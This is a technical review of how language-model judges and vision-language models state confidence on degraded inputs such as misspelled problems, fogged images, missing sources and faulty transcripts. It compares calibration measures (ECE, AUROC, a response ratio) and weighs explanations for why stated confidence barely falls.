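Averaged over the four models, training lowered the ECE from 0.41 to 0.30 and raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half of the improvement in ECE but lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.64. Training on the answers and confidence values without the reasoning left the ECE at 0.41, so the models seem to have benefited from learning to assess the passages. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points for three models but fell by about five for Llama, whose calibration improved the most.

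The rule about contradictions would work badly for many judges. A judge that checks a summary against its sources can't rely on memory, because the sources determine whether the summary is right. If the sources conflict, the judge should report the conflict or lower its confidence.

### Misspelled mathematics problems

Spelling mistakes are milder damage, because a careful human reader can usually still work out the text. In *DisCal*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 30% of the words in mathematics problems, so "divided" might become "diided", but left the numbers unchanged.

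Spelling mistakes in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, cut the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 85.7% to 59.1% and raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7% to 35.8%. Confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 95.4% on the clean problems and 94.9% on the misspelled ones. Confidence would then have fallen by 0.5 points while accuracy fell by 26.6, a response ratio of 0.02.

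Measuring confidence at the final answer may explain part of this. The model writes out its reasoning first, and once it has calculated a result, it is almost certain to repeat it. The probability of the final tokens can therefore be high even if the reasoning is based on a misreading of the question.

Zhang and colleagues compared several other signals on misspelled problems, including the model's stated confidence after it reviews its own answer. The table shows results for the same DeepSeek model on GSM8K and on AIME, a set of much harder competition problems.

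| Signal | GSM8K, ECE | GSM8K, AUROC | AIME, ECE | AIME, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence after review | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Agreement over five calls | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| DisCal | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Agreement across five calls was by far the best of the three simple signals on GSM8K. The average entropy of the five answers, which is 0 when they are all the same and grows as they vary more, also rose from 0.24 when the researchers misspelled 10% of words to 0.42 at 30%.

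DisCal combines this scatter with the token probabilities:

adjusted confidence = C × 1 / (1 + e^−(−3.11 H + 1.21 S + 0.90))

C is the token-probability confidence, H is the entropy of the five answers and S is the share of the most common one. The researchers fitted the three constants on misspelled GSM8K problems. If C is 0.9995 and the five answers split three to two, H is 0.673, S is 0.6 and the adjusted confidence is 0.385. Even when all five answers agree, the adjusted confidence can't exceed 0.89, so DisCal would be underconfident on clean problems that a model nearly always gets right.

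Those numbers come from a misspelled question in which a real user asked how much more likely, as a percentage, one roll of a die is than another. The probabilities are one half and one quarter. Three answers were 25%, which the benchmark counts as right, and two were 100%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the misspelling, but it may not be the cause. The question is ambiguous even when spelled correctly, because one half is 25 percentage points more than one quarter and also 100% more.

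Repeated calls may not work as well for judges as they did in mathematics. On the clean JudgeBench pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each gave the same verdict on almost every call, even though they were often wrong. Spelling mistakes might make their verdicts vary more, but the mathematics results don't show whether they would.

### The same question in other words

Some changes to a text should leave confidence alone, because they keep its meaning. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, argue that a good confidence estimate should meet three criteria in addition to being calibrated:

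- **Robustness:** the confidence in an answer stays the same when the prompt is a rewording with the same meaning.
- **Stability:** two answers with the same meaning, such as "ovary" and "the ovary", get the same confidence.
- **Sensitivity:** answers with different meanings get different confidences.

They measure robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across rewordings, averaged over questions.

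A simulation shows why calibration alone is too weak a test. Xia and colleagues gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a random difficulty and generated ten answers to each, which were right less often for harder questions. One estimator ignored the answers and stated the average success rate for the question. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, which would be excellent for a real model. But it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence, so its sensitivity was zero.

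They then tested five ways of measuring nine models' confidence on factual questions from four datasets. One way was to ask the model to state its confidence, and they used seven versions of this request. Some asked for a number from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and others used the word "certainty" or "probability", or offered phrases such as "almost certain". Stated confidence varied more with the wording than the other four measures did. For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on the request.

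Stated confidence was stable across answers with the same meaning, but it also changed little when the meaning changed. When asked about the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral Large stated confidence between 0.85 and 0.95 for every answer in the published example, including drama, rock and reggae. Only two methods distinguished different answers better than random numbers did. One used the token probability of the answer, and the other asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the word "True".

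The sensitivity criterion is too strict as a general rule. Rock and reggae are both wrong, so an ideal observer could give both answers a confidence near zero. Confidence needs to differ only between right and wrong answers. The measure doesn't check which answers are right, so it takes little compute but can give a high score to differences that carry no information.

### Judges of reworded solutions

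*ConfProBench* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025) tested judges with harmless changes of this kind. It gave 14 vision-language models 1,200 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, from middle-school to competition level, each with a step-by-step solution by another model. The judge stated a probability, p, that each step was correct.

A p of at least 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct" with confidence p, and a lower p counts as a verdict of "incorrect" with confidence 1 − p. For example, a p of 0.05 is a verdict of "incorrect" with confidence 0.95.

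The researchers split the problems into three sets of 400. In one set, GPT-4o replaced ordinary words in the solution with synonyms, and in another it rearranged the sentences. In the third, the researchers scaled or rotated the pictures, inverted their colors or added noise. They checked all the changes by hand and redid any that altered the meaning or hid something essential.

Because these changes remove no relevant information, stable confidence is the right response to them, provided that accuracy is stable too.

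#### Three scores

The robustness score combines three measurements. In the formula, a is the share of steps where confidence changed by more than 0.01, b is the average size of those changes, and d is the share of steps where it changed by more than 0.2:

robustness = 0.4 (1 − a) + 0.4 (1 − 5b) + 0.2 (1 − 5d)

For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a was 0.158, b was 0.063 and d was 0.0004. These values give a score of 0.81, the highest of the 14.

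To calculate the sensitivity score, the researchers take each type of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread diagram, and subtract the average p on steps with that error from the average p on correct steps. The score is the mean of these differences.

The calibration score depends half on the ordinary ECE and half on the gap between the ECEs of two classes, correct and incorrect:

calibration = 0.5 (1 − 5 × ECE) + 0.5 (1 − gap)

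The table gives the scores of six judges, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Robustness | Sensitivity | Calibration | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.1 | 15.9 | 41.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.6 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 30.7 | 62.0 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3-38B | 49.9 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 7.0 |

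Qwen2.5-VL-32B was robust to changes in wording or picture but insensitive to errors. On average, it gave incorrect steps a probability only 16 points lower than correct ones. The difference was 48 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence changed more often when only the wording or the picture changed.

A judge that always stated a confidence of 0.9 would have a perfect robustness score of 100 and a sensitivity of 0. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is not far from this, with a robustness of 74.7 and a sensitivity of 3.2. A high robustness score is therefore a good sign only if the judge also reacts to changes that matter.

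Across the models, rearranging sentences changed confidence more than substituting synonyms or altering pictures did. A fall in accuracy may have justified some of that change, but the robustness score penalizes every change.

#### What the sensitivity score leaves out

"Sensitivity" here means sensitivity to errors in the solution being judged, not to the quality of the judge's evidence. If a judge is sure that one step is correct and equally sure that another is wrong, p drops from 0.95 to 0.05, but the confidence is 0.95 both times. Zhou and colleagues argue that the sensitivity of p reflects the sensitivity of confidence because one is a simple function of the other, but this example shows that it needn't. A judge could have the highest possible sensitivity score and still be just as confident after half the text is removed.

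The calibration score has a different problem. The researchers describe its two classes as correct and incorrect steps, but their numbers don't fit that description. Gemini's ECE for the incorrect class was 87.6%, which would mean it missed nearly all the incorrect steps, yet it was one of the best judges at classifying steps. The numbers do fit if the classes are the judge's right and wrong verdicts.

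On that reading, the class ECEs show how confident each judge was when it was wrong. Gemini's average confidence was 94% on right verdicts and 88% on wrong ones, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's was 91% and 89%, and GPT-4o's was 89% and 77%. Even when given the complete solution, most of these judges were almost as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones.

### Judges with missing text

Very few experiments remove text from a judge's evidence, and those that do mostly measure accuracy, abstention or agreement between judges. No published test seems to truncate, withhold or mistranscribe a judge's text in graded steps and compare the judge's stated confidence with its accuracy at each step.

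Judges are less accurate when the source document is withheld. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three judges found unsupported claims with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy was 0.78 to 0.80 with it and 0.57 to 0.59 without it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, a calibrated judge would have to lower its average confidence by about 0.2 when the source is removed.

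A missing source can be hard to notice from the answer alone. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages did not give a figure. Without the passages, the judge flagged no problem with this cautious reply in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified one that listed a price per square foot.

The amount of missing text is a poor measure of how badly the input is degraded. In another test, Kumar and colleagues kept only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims, and the judge still found 98% as many errors as it had with the full source. But removing even one sentence could make a correct verdict impossible if the verdict depends on it.

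#### Declining when the evidence is gone

Judges that can decline to give a verdict often do so when their evidence is missing. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 real claims with passages to check them against. The judges could answer that a claim was supported or refuted, that the evidence conflicted, or that there was not enough information. When the researchers left only passages about other claims, the judges still decided on 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of those decisions may have been right, because a model can remember the facts behind a well-known claim.

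When the evidence was complete, a judge with nine billion parameters was right on 186 of the 300 claims, while a model from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156. The larger judge got fewer right because it declined far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

Models are less careful in some other tasks. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on choosing the legal holding a court had relied on from a list with the right one removed. Most of the language models still chose a holding, some in more than four out of five cases. This looks more like the results on yes-or-no questions about foggy photographs, where models rarely used the option to decline.

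A verdict can be certain even when information is missing. For example, if a patient already has enough points on a clinical scale for a diagnosis, and no remaining item can lower the total, the missing items can't change the diagnosis. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell such cases from ones where the missing information could change the conclusion. The models made both kinds of mistake, but they judged too early more often than they declined to judge unnecessarily. Efforts to reduce one kind of mistake tended to increase the other.

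#### Disagreement as a warning

Agreement between different judges may also fall when text is missing. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 with all the materials. It fell to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. The average score GPT-5.4 Pro gave also rose by 0.87 points without the regulation, which an operator who saw only the scores might have mistaken for better essays.

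A judge may record a problem with its evidence and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect the problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges first listed the evidence for and against a claim. Some listed evidence on both sides and then chose one side, although their instructions allowed them to call the evidence mixed. Llama's answer about the *Simpsons* planet followed the same pattern.

#### Errors that look normal

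Bad transcripts may be the hardest case for a judge because speech-recognition software usually writes real words, so its errors are less visible than misspellings. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that many of the software's substitutions sounded like the original word and made sense in context. Even the transcript with the fewest errors had two wrong place names. The study concludes that people checking such transcripts would find these errors very hard to spot.

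A judge that receives only the transcript is like the observer who doesn't know that the noise has increased. If the transcript of a police interview names the wrong town but the sentence still reads well, the text gives the judge no reason to be less sure. The operator would have to provide one, for example by passing on the speech recognizer's confidence in each word or by giving the judge the original recording.

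## Why does stated confidence react so little?

A judge that receives a plausible but wrong transcript has no reason to doubt it. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also state high confidence when they can detect that the input is bad. When thick fog obscured the scene, Qwen3-VL-2B nearly always declined to answer if it was allowed to, but stated high confidence if it had to answer.

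Four explanations have some evidence. The stated number may reflect whether the model would stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. It may be a stock reply, like "fine" in answer to "how are you?". The model may be answering from what it expects rather than from the input. Or it may tend to accept any claim on a subject it knows little about. The explanations imply different results when an input gets worse, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on a judge with degraded inputs.

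### Readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, a model answered a question and then, in a separate call, stated how likely its answer was to be correct. In the second, it received the question and its answer again and had to choose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The first-stage prompts did not mention this choice.

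Kumaran then measured how well the confidence predicted two things: whether the answer was correct, and whether the model later withheld it. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

The AUROC for abstention is the probability that a random answer the model kept had higher confidence than a random answer it withheld. A positive gap between this AUROC and the AUROC for correctness means that confidence predicts whether the model keeps an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

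The main test used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, which answered without reasoning first. Each model answered factual questions with four options and harder science questions with ten, for eight combinations of model and question set. The table gives the range over these combinations. The second row leaves out Gemma 4 on the science questions, where it almost always gave the same number.

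| Confidence measure | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, in ten verbal classes | 0.53–0.65 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Stated, from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.46–0.88 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Token probabilities | 0.62–0.80 | 0.62–0.84 | −0.06 to 0.14 |

The median gap was 0.13 for the verbal classes, 0.20 for the 0–100 scale and 0.02 for token probabilities. Four models that reason before answering showed the same pattern, with a median gap of 0.16 for stated confidence.

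A large gap between how well stated confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness doesn't always mean that it predicts abstention better than token probabilities do. On the factual questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence and its token probabilities both predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84. Stated confidence had the larger gap only because it predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.74 for token probabilities.

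#### Could it be a cut-off on a truth signal?

Stated confidence could also predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness if it were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer whose confidence is below some cut-off, its confidence predicts perfectly which answers it withholds, but the noise makes it a less accurate predictor of which answers are correct.

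To test this rival account, Kumaran measured the evidence for an answer by token-probability confidence, and used a regression to remove from stated confidence everything that this measure could predict. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. But the remainder of the verbal-class confidence predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran did the reverse, removing from token-probability confidence everything that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

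The test is weaker than it looks, because noise in the stated confidence can predict a decision that depends on that confidence. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.6 in each of two answers, but noise leads the model to state 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other. With a cut-off at 0.5, it keeps the first answer and withholds the second. Subtracting 0.6 from each stated confidence leaves +0.2 and −0.2, which predict the decisions perfectly but carry no information about whether either answer is correct. Kumaran found the same pattern.

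The result shows that the stated confidence and the later decision share some factor that is unrelated to correctness and persists across separate calls. This could be a readiness to commit, or a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model repeats when it decides. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call this shared factor.

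#### Changing the decision from inside

Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to Gemma 4's activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, recorded just after the model had answered and before any prompt mentioned withholding the answer. In predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.94. In predicting whether the answer was correct, its AUROC was only 0.66.

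Kumaran then altered the activations to test whether the decision would change. Kumaran took the difference between the average activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part of this direction that overlapped with the corresponding direction for token probabilities. Shifting Gemma 4's activations along the remaining direction towards low confidence, while the model was deciding whether to answer, made it withhold more answers. Shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with.

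This is causal evidence that activity specific to stated confidence can influence whether a model stands by an answer. But it comes from one model, and pushing along the token-probability direction also changed the decision. Kumaran did not try the same separation in Gemma 3, where the two directions nearly coincided.

If stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit to its answer, degradation should lower confidence only as far as it lowers that readiness. In fog, Qwen3-VL-2B declined almost every question and still stated a confidence of 0.90, which seems to contradict this. But the model in the fog experiment could avoid giving an answer, whereas Kumaran's models decided what to do with an answer they had already given. A model may prefer not to name an object in fog, yet stand by the name once it has given one.

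### Stock numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models from 2025 and 2026 to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and popular misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, which it did for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

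The preference for round numbers remained when Dai and Wang changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71 to 83% of replies were multiples of five, although only a fifth of the available values are. On a scale from 3 to 38, the models gave multiples of five at least 58% of the time, and up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the scale.

The favorite values were all 90, 95 or 100, which kept stated confidence high. Rounding alone wouldn't stop it from falling, because a model can round to 50 as easily as to 95. Confidence still tended to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, so the few replies that used other values, or the choice among the favorites, carried information.

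Smaller models come closer to stating the same confidence for every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven models with three to nine billion parameters. On average, the models stated a confidence of at least 95 for 91.7% of their answers. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never went below 50. AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, and Cacioli points out that ranking answers by confidence is of little use to an operator when up to 97% of them share practically the same confidence.

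Cacioli argues that the models contain more information about difficulty than their stated confidence conveys, because their average confidence in a question had a correlation of 0.50 with its difficulty. But that average seems to be taken over the stated numbers themselves. If so, the correlation shows that small departures from the stock number carry useful information about difficulty when averaged across seven models. It doesn't show whether any one model has information that its stated confidence leaves out.

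Larger models don't necessarily vary their stated confidence more. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 292 of 296 science answers, of which 60% were right.

#### Training that rewards sounding sure

Training on human preferences is one likely source of high stock confidence scores. In this training, a reward model scores a language model's replies, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical replies with different confidence scores added at the end. The reward models consistently preferred the reply with the higher confidence score, whether people had judged that reply good or bad.

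Reward models can also penalize doubt expressed in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a reward model that gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with expressions of certainty, and −1.86 to statements with expressions of doubt. The human ratings behind such training showed a bias against expressions of doubt but no preference for expressions of certainty. A model could therefore learn to avoid expressing doubt without being asked to sound sure.

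Both papers are from 2024, and developers may have changed their reward models since. The findings also better explain why stated confidence is high than why it reacts so little. To keep confidence from falling when inputs are degraded, training would have to teach the model to state a high number regardless of the input.

If a model gives stock numbers, its average confidence should barely move under degradation, and any fall should come from a few replies that switch to a lower stock number. For example, if blur led a judge to state 85 instead of 95 for one photograph in five, its average would drop by only two points. Gemma-4-E2B stated 1.00 on both clear and foggy photographs, which fits this well.

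Other results don't fit the explanation that models print 95 out of habit. InternVL's stated confidence fell sharply in fog on yes-or-no questions but not when it had to name an object, so the model was able to give low numbers. A habit of printing 95 also can't explain why token probabilities, like stated confidence, fall too little.

### Answering from expectation

Token probabilities would stay high if a model paid little attention to the damaged part of its input. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured this by blurring only the part of a picture that a question asks about. If the question is whether there is a spoon on the table, a detection program finds the spoon and blurs it. Zhang's Visual Sensitivity Index compares the probabilities of the model's next token before and after:

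VSI = Σ p(clean) × log [ p(clean) / p(blurred) ]

The sum runs over the possible tokens. The index is 0 if the blur doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows the more they change. Zhang calls a model insensitive to a picture if the index is below 0.05. With only two possible answers, a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 in the probability of "yes" gives an index of about 0.05, so a model that Zhang calls insensitive may still have reacted a little.

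Zhang tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about what a picture shows. Between 40% and 97% of the cases were insensitive, depending on the model and the question set. The models, even those from different developers, tended to be insensitive to the same pictures.

Information about blur seems to reach the models. On 83 insensitive cases, a simple classifier could tell from the output of each model's image encoder whether the picture was blurred, with an accuracy of 72 to 79%, where guessing gives 50%. The models' most likely answer changed in only 2 to 11% of the same cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the blur but the language part of the model often doesn't use it. This doesn't quite follow, since a spoon can be visibly blurred and still be recognizable, and then the model should keep its answer.

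Some of the answers that didn't react were confidently wrong. Zhang took the least sensitive fifth of the cases for each model and counted the wrong answers whose token probability was above that model's median. These typically made up 25 to 30% of that fifth on HallusionBench, a set with many charts and visual illusions, compared with 10 to 25% on a set about basic visual features and 5 to 15% on a set about whether an object is present.

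However, insensitivity did not reliably indicate an error. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the error rate on object questions was 10.5% in the least sensitive fifth and zero in the most sensitive fifth. On questions about basic visual features, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, 15% compared with 25% for the most sensitive fifth.

"Confident" in these counts refers to token probabilities. Zhang also asked the models to state their confidence, which had almost no correlation with the index on the object questions (between −0.08 and 0.05). On those questions, stated confidence was therefore almost useless for telling whether an answer depended on the relevant part of the picture.

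Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive in 42% of cases when Zhang blurred part of a picture, but in only 6% when Zhang blurred the whole picture. Fog also covers the whole picture, so neglect of the input better explains why a judge overlooks a smudged date on a contract than why one stays confident in thick fog.

#### Driving without a picture

A model can also answer from expectation when there is no image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark with 20,498 questions about driving scenes and 17 conditions, including corrupted images and text alone. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), DriveBench showed that models often give plausible answers with no visual basis. In one set of multiple-choice questions about a vehicle's behavior, the correct answer was "going straight"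 about 78.6% of the time, so models could score well without seeing the image.

A model that always answers "going straight" is right 78.6% of the time with or without a picture, so it should state a confidence of 0.786 in both cases. A model's confidence should fall only if losing the picture makes its answers less reliable. Fauzan and Surya's plain grey image is a cleaner test because the model had only a one-in-four chance of being right from prior expectations alone, yet it stated a confidence of 0.90.

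If stated confidence reacts little because the model relies on expectation, both token probabilities and stated confidence on a badly degraded input should be close to their values with no input, and the answers should shift towards the model's estimate of what is most common. The grey-image results match the first prediction. But most of the same models declined to answer in thick fog when given the option, so the poor visibility did affect their output.

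### Accepting unfamiliar claims

A judge always assesses someone else's claim, and seeing that claim may raise the judge's confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. Their example is a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might be 60% confident that Kang was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that Kang was born in 1990. Both can't be true, so the two confidences should total at most 100%.

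Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea on Qwen3-8B with 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, the model produced ten candidate answers and then judged each candidate in a separate call. Its confidence in a candidate was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The researchers added up the ten confidences, giving less weight to candidates that repeated or didn't contradict one another.

If the model's confidence reflected the limits of its knowledge, the total would be near 1 for questions it could answer and near 0 for those it couldn't. Some totals for wrongly answered questions were near 0, but many were very high. Both the mean and the median were higher for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right, so the model accepted more rival answers on questions it was less able to answer. Many totals for correctly answered questions were also above 1, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin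 attribute to lucky guesses.

Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence, or DINCO, corrects for this by dividing a confidence by the total whenever the total exceeds 1:

adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence)

If a model gives its own answer a confidence of 0.8, a second answer 0.7 and a third 0.5, the total is 2.0 and the adjusted confidence is 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4. DINCO averages this value with the share of repeated calls that give the same answer. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, the division alone lowered the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171, and the full method lowered it to 0.097.

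The case is weaker for confidence stated as a number. When GPT-4.1 stated its confidence on hard factual questions, DINCO had a better ECE than agreement over repeated calls (0.161 versus 0.220) but a worse AUROC (0.605 versus 0.750).

Degrading an input gives a judge less information about the claim, so a suggestible judge should become more likely to accept incompatible claims. It might be 80% confident that a smudged contract ends in March and, in a separate call, 80% confident that it ends in May. Llama's answer about the *Simpsons* planet, which repeated a false passage with 80% confidence, looks like an example of this.

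The models' answers to yes-or-no questions about foggy objects are evidence against suggestibility, because they drifted towards "no", whereas a suggestible model would have drifted towards "yes". Suggestibility may therefore matter more for recalling facts than for seeing objects, unless the models took those questions to be about visibility.

### A parallel in people

People also take too little account of how reliable their evidence is. In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence (how clearly it points one way) from its weight (how reliable it is). In one of their studies, people had to infer from a series of spins whether a biased coin favored heads or tails. If the coin lands on its favored side three times in five, 3 heads in 3 spins and 10 heads in 17 spins both imply a 0.77 probability that the coin favors heads. But people were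 more confident after 3 out of 3, because the result looks more one-sided. Like the short series of spins, a foggy photograph may seem to point clearly to one answer and yet be unreliable. This analogy gives no reason to think that a language model arrives at its confidence as people do.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations can all be true because they concern different steps. A judge might ignore the smudged part of a scan, accept the date in the summary just because it appears there, become ready to stand by its verdict, and then report that readiness as a confidence of 95. It might also misjudge how noisy its evidence is, like the observer who assumes a clean input. Only the extreme versions exclude each other; for example, a stated confidence that never changes can't also follow the judge's readiness to commit.

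An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would take cases whose correct verdicts are known and give a judge each case with a clean input, with several levels of degradation, and with no input. After each verdict, they would use separate calls to ask for the judge's confidence in that verdict, its confidence in the opposite verdict, and a decision to keep or withdraw the verdict. They would also record token probabilities.

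| Explanation | Expected result as the input gets worse | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to commit | Stated confidence falls only as far as the judge withdraws more verdicts | The judge withdraws most verdicts but states the same confidence |
| Stock number | The same few high values recur, whatever happens to the other measures | Stated confidence falls steadily through many values |
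| Expectation | Token probabilities stay close to their values with no input | Token probabilities fall along with accuracy |
| Suggestibility | Confidence in the verdict and in its opposite add up to more and more above 1 | The two confidences still add up to about 1 |

The most informative addition would be to ask the judge whether it keeps or withdraws its verdict, because this separates two explanations for high stated confidence. A judge that states 95 on a heavily degraded input and keeps its verdict may be reporting readiness to commit, but if it withdraws the verdict, the 95 is probably a stock reply. The request would need the same wording throughout, since in Kumaran's experiment GPT-4o withheld 72% of its factual answers when the prompt urged caution and 35% when it didn't.

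## How should under-reaction be measured?

A test for under-reaction has to measure the fall in accuracy and the fall in confidence on the same items. The usual measures, expected calibration error (ECE) and error-detection AUROC, each describe one set of answers. They can look good, or even improve, while a judge's confidence stays flat as its inputs get worse.

### A judge that always states 0.90

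Suppose a judge states a confidence of 0.90 for every verdict, and 90% of its verdicts are right. Its ECE is 0, the best possible value, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this as a "degenerate" case of calibration.

Real models come close to it. In Ferdous's follow-up on food photographs, the stated confidence of the uncompressed two-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. The same model's token probabilities had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a better AUROC, 0.95.

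Now suppose blur cuts the judge's accuracy to 0.50. The table compares a judge that still states a confidence of 0.90 with one that lowers its confidence to 0.50 on every verdict. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Clean, states 0.90 | Blurred, still states 0.90 | Blurred, states 0.50 |
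|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

AUROC is the same in all three columns because each value compares verdicts within only one condition. If we pool 100 clean and 100 blurred images, the judge whose confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.50 has an AUROC of 0.74, while the judge whose confidence never changes stays at 0.5. An AUROC for degraded inputs is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the researchers pooled them with clean ones.

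ECE shows the failure in this example, but it can miss it in others. If a judge's stated confidence stays at 0.70 while its accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.65, its ECE improves from 0.15 to 0.05.

### The response ratio

The response ratio measures the reaction directly:

response ratio = (clean confidence − degraded confidence) / (clean accuracy − degraded accuracy)

Both confidences are averages. In Ferdous's low-light test, the ratio was about 0.04 (0.029 / 0.770) for Qwen2-VL's stated confidence and about 0.07 (0.057 / 0.770) for its token probabilities.

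Using the follow-up's accuracy of 0.60 instead of 0.22, with the same falls in confidence, would give ratios of about 0.07 and 0.15, so a dispute over accuracy can double the ratio.

#### When 1 is the wrong target

A ratio of 1 means that the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same on clean and degraded inputs. This is the right target for a judge that is calibrated on clean inputs. It is also right if an operator has measured a constant gap and subtracts it from every confidence. If the judge starts out miscalibrated and the operator uses its raw confidence, the target becomes:

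target ratio = 1 + (clean confidence − clean accuracy) / fall in accuracy

A judge with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70 on clean inputs is already overconfident. If its accuracy falls to 0.50, its confidence has to fall by 0.40 to match, which is 2 times the fall in accuracy. Qwen2-VL started slightly underconfident, so its target ratio in low light was about 0.88.

Chance also limits how far confidence should fall. A judge that guesses between pass and fail is right half the time, so its confidence should not fall below 0.5 if it is calibrated. If the judge states 0 to mean "I can't tell", its ratio will be far above 1, but this may only reflect a different interpretation of the scale.

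The mix of test items can hide the collapse. When Fauzan and Surya's models answered "no" to nearly everything in thick fog, their accuracy was 50% only because "no" was correct half the time. If "no" had been correct nine times in ten, their accuracy would have been about 90%, leaving little drop in accuracy to compare with their confidence.

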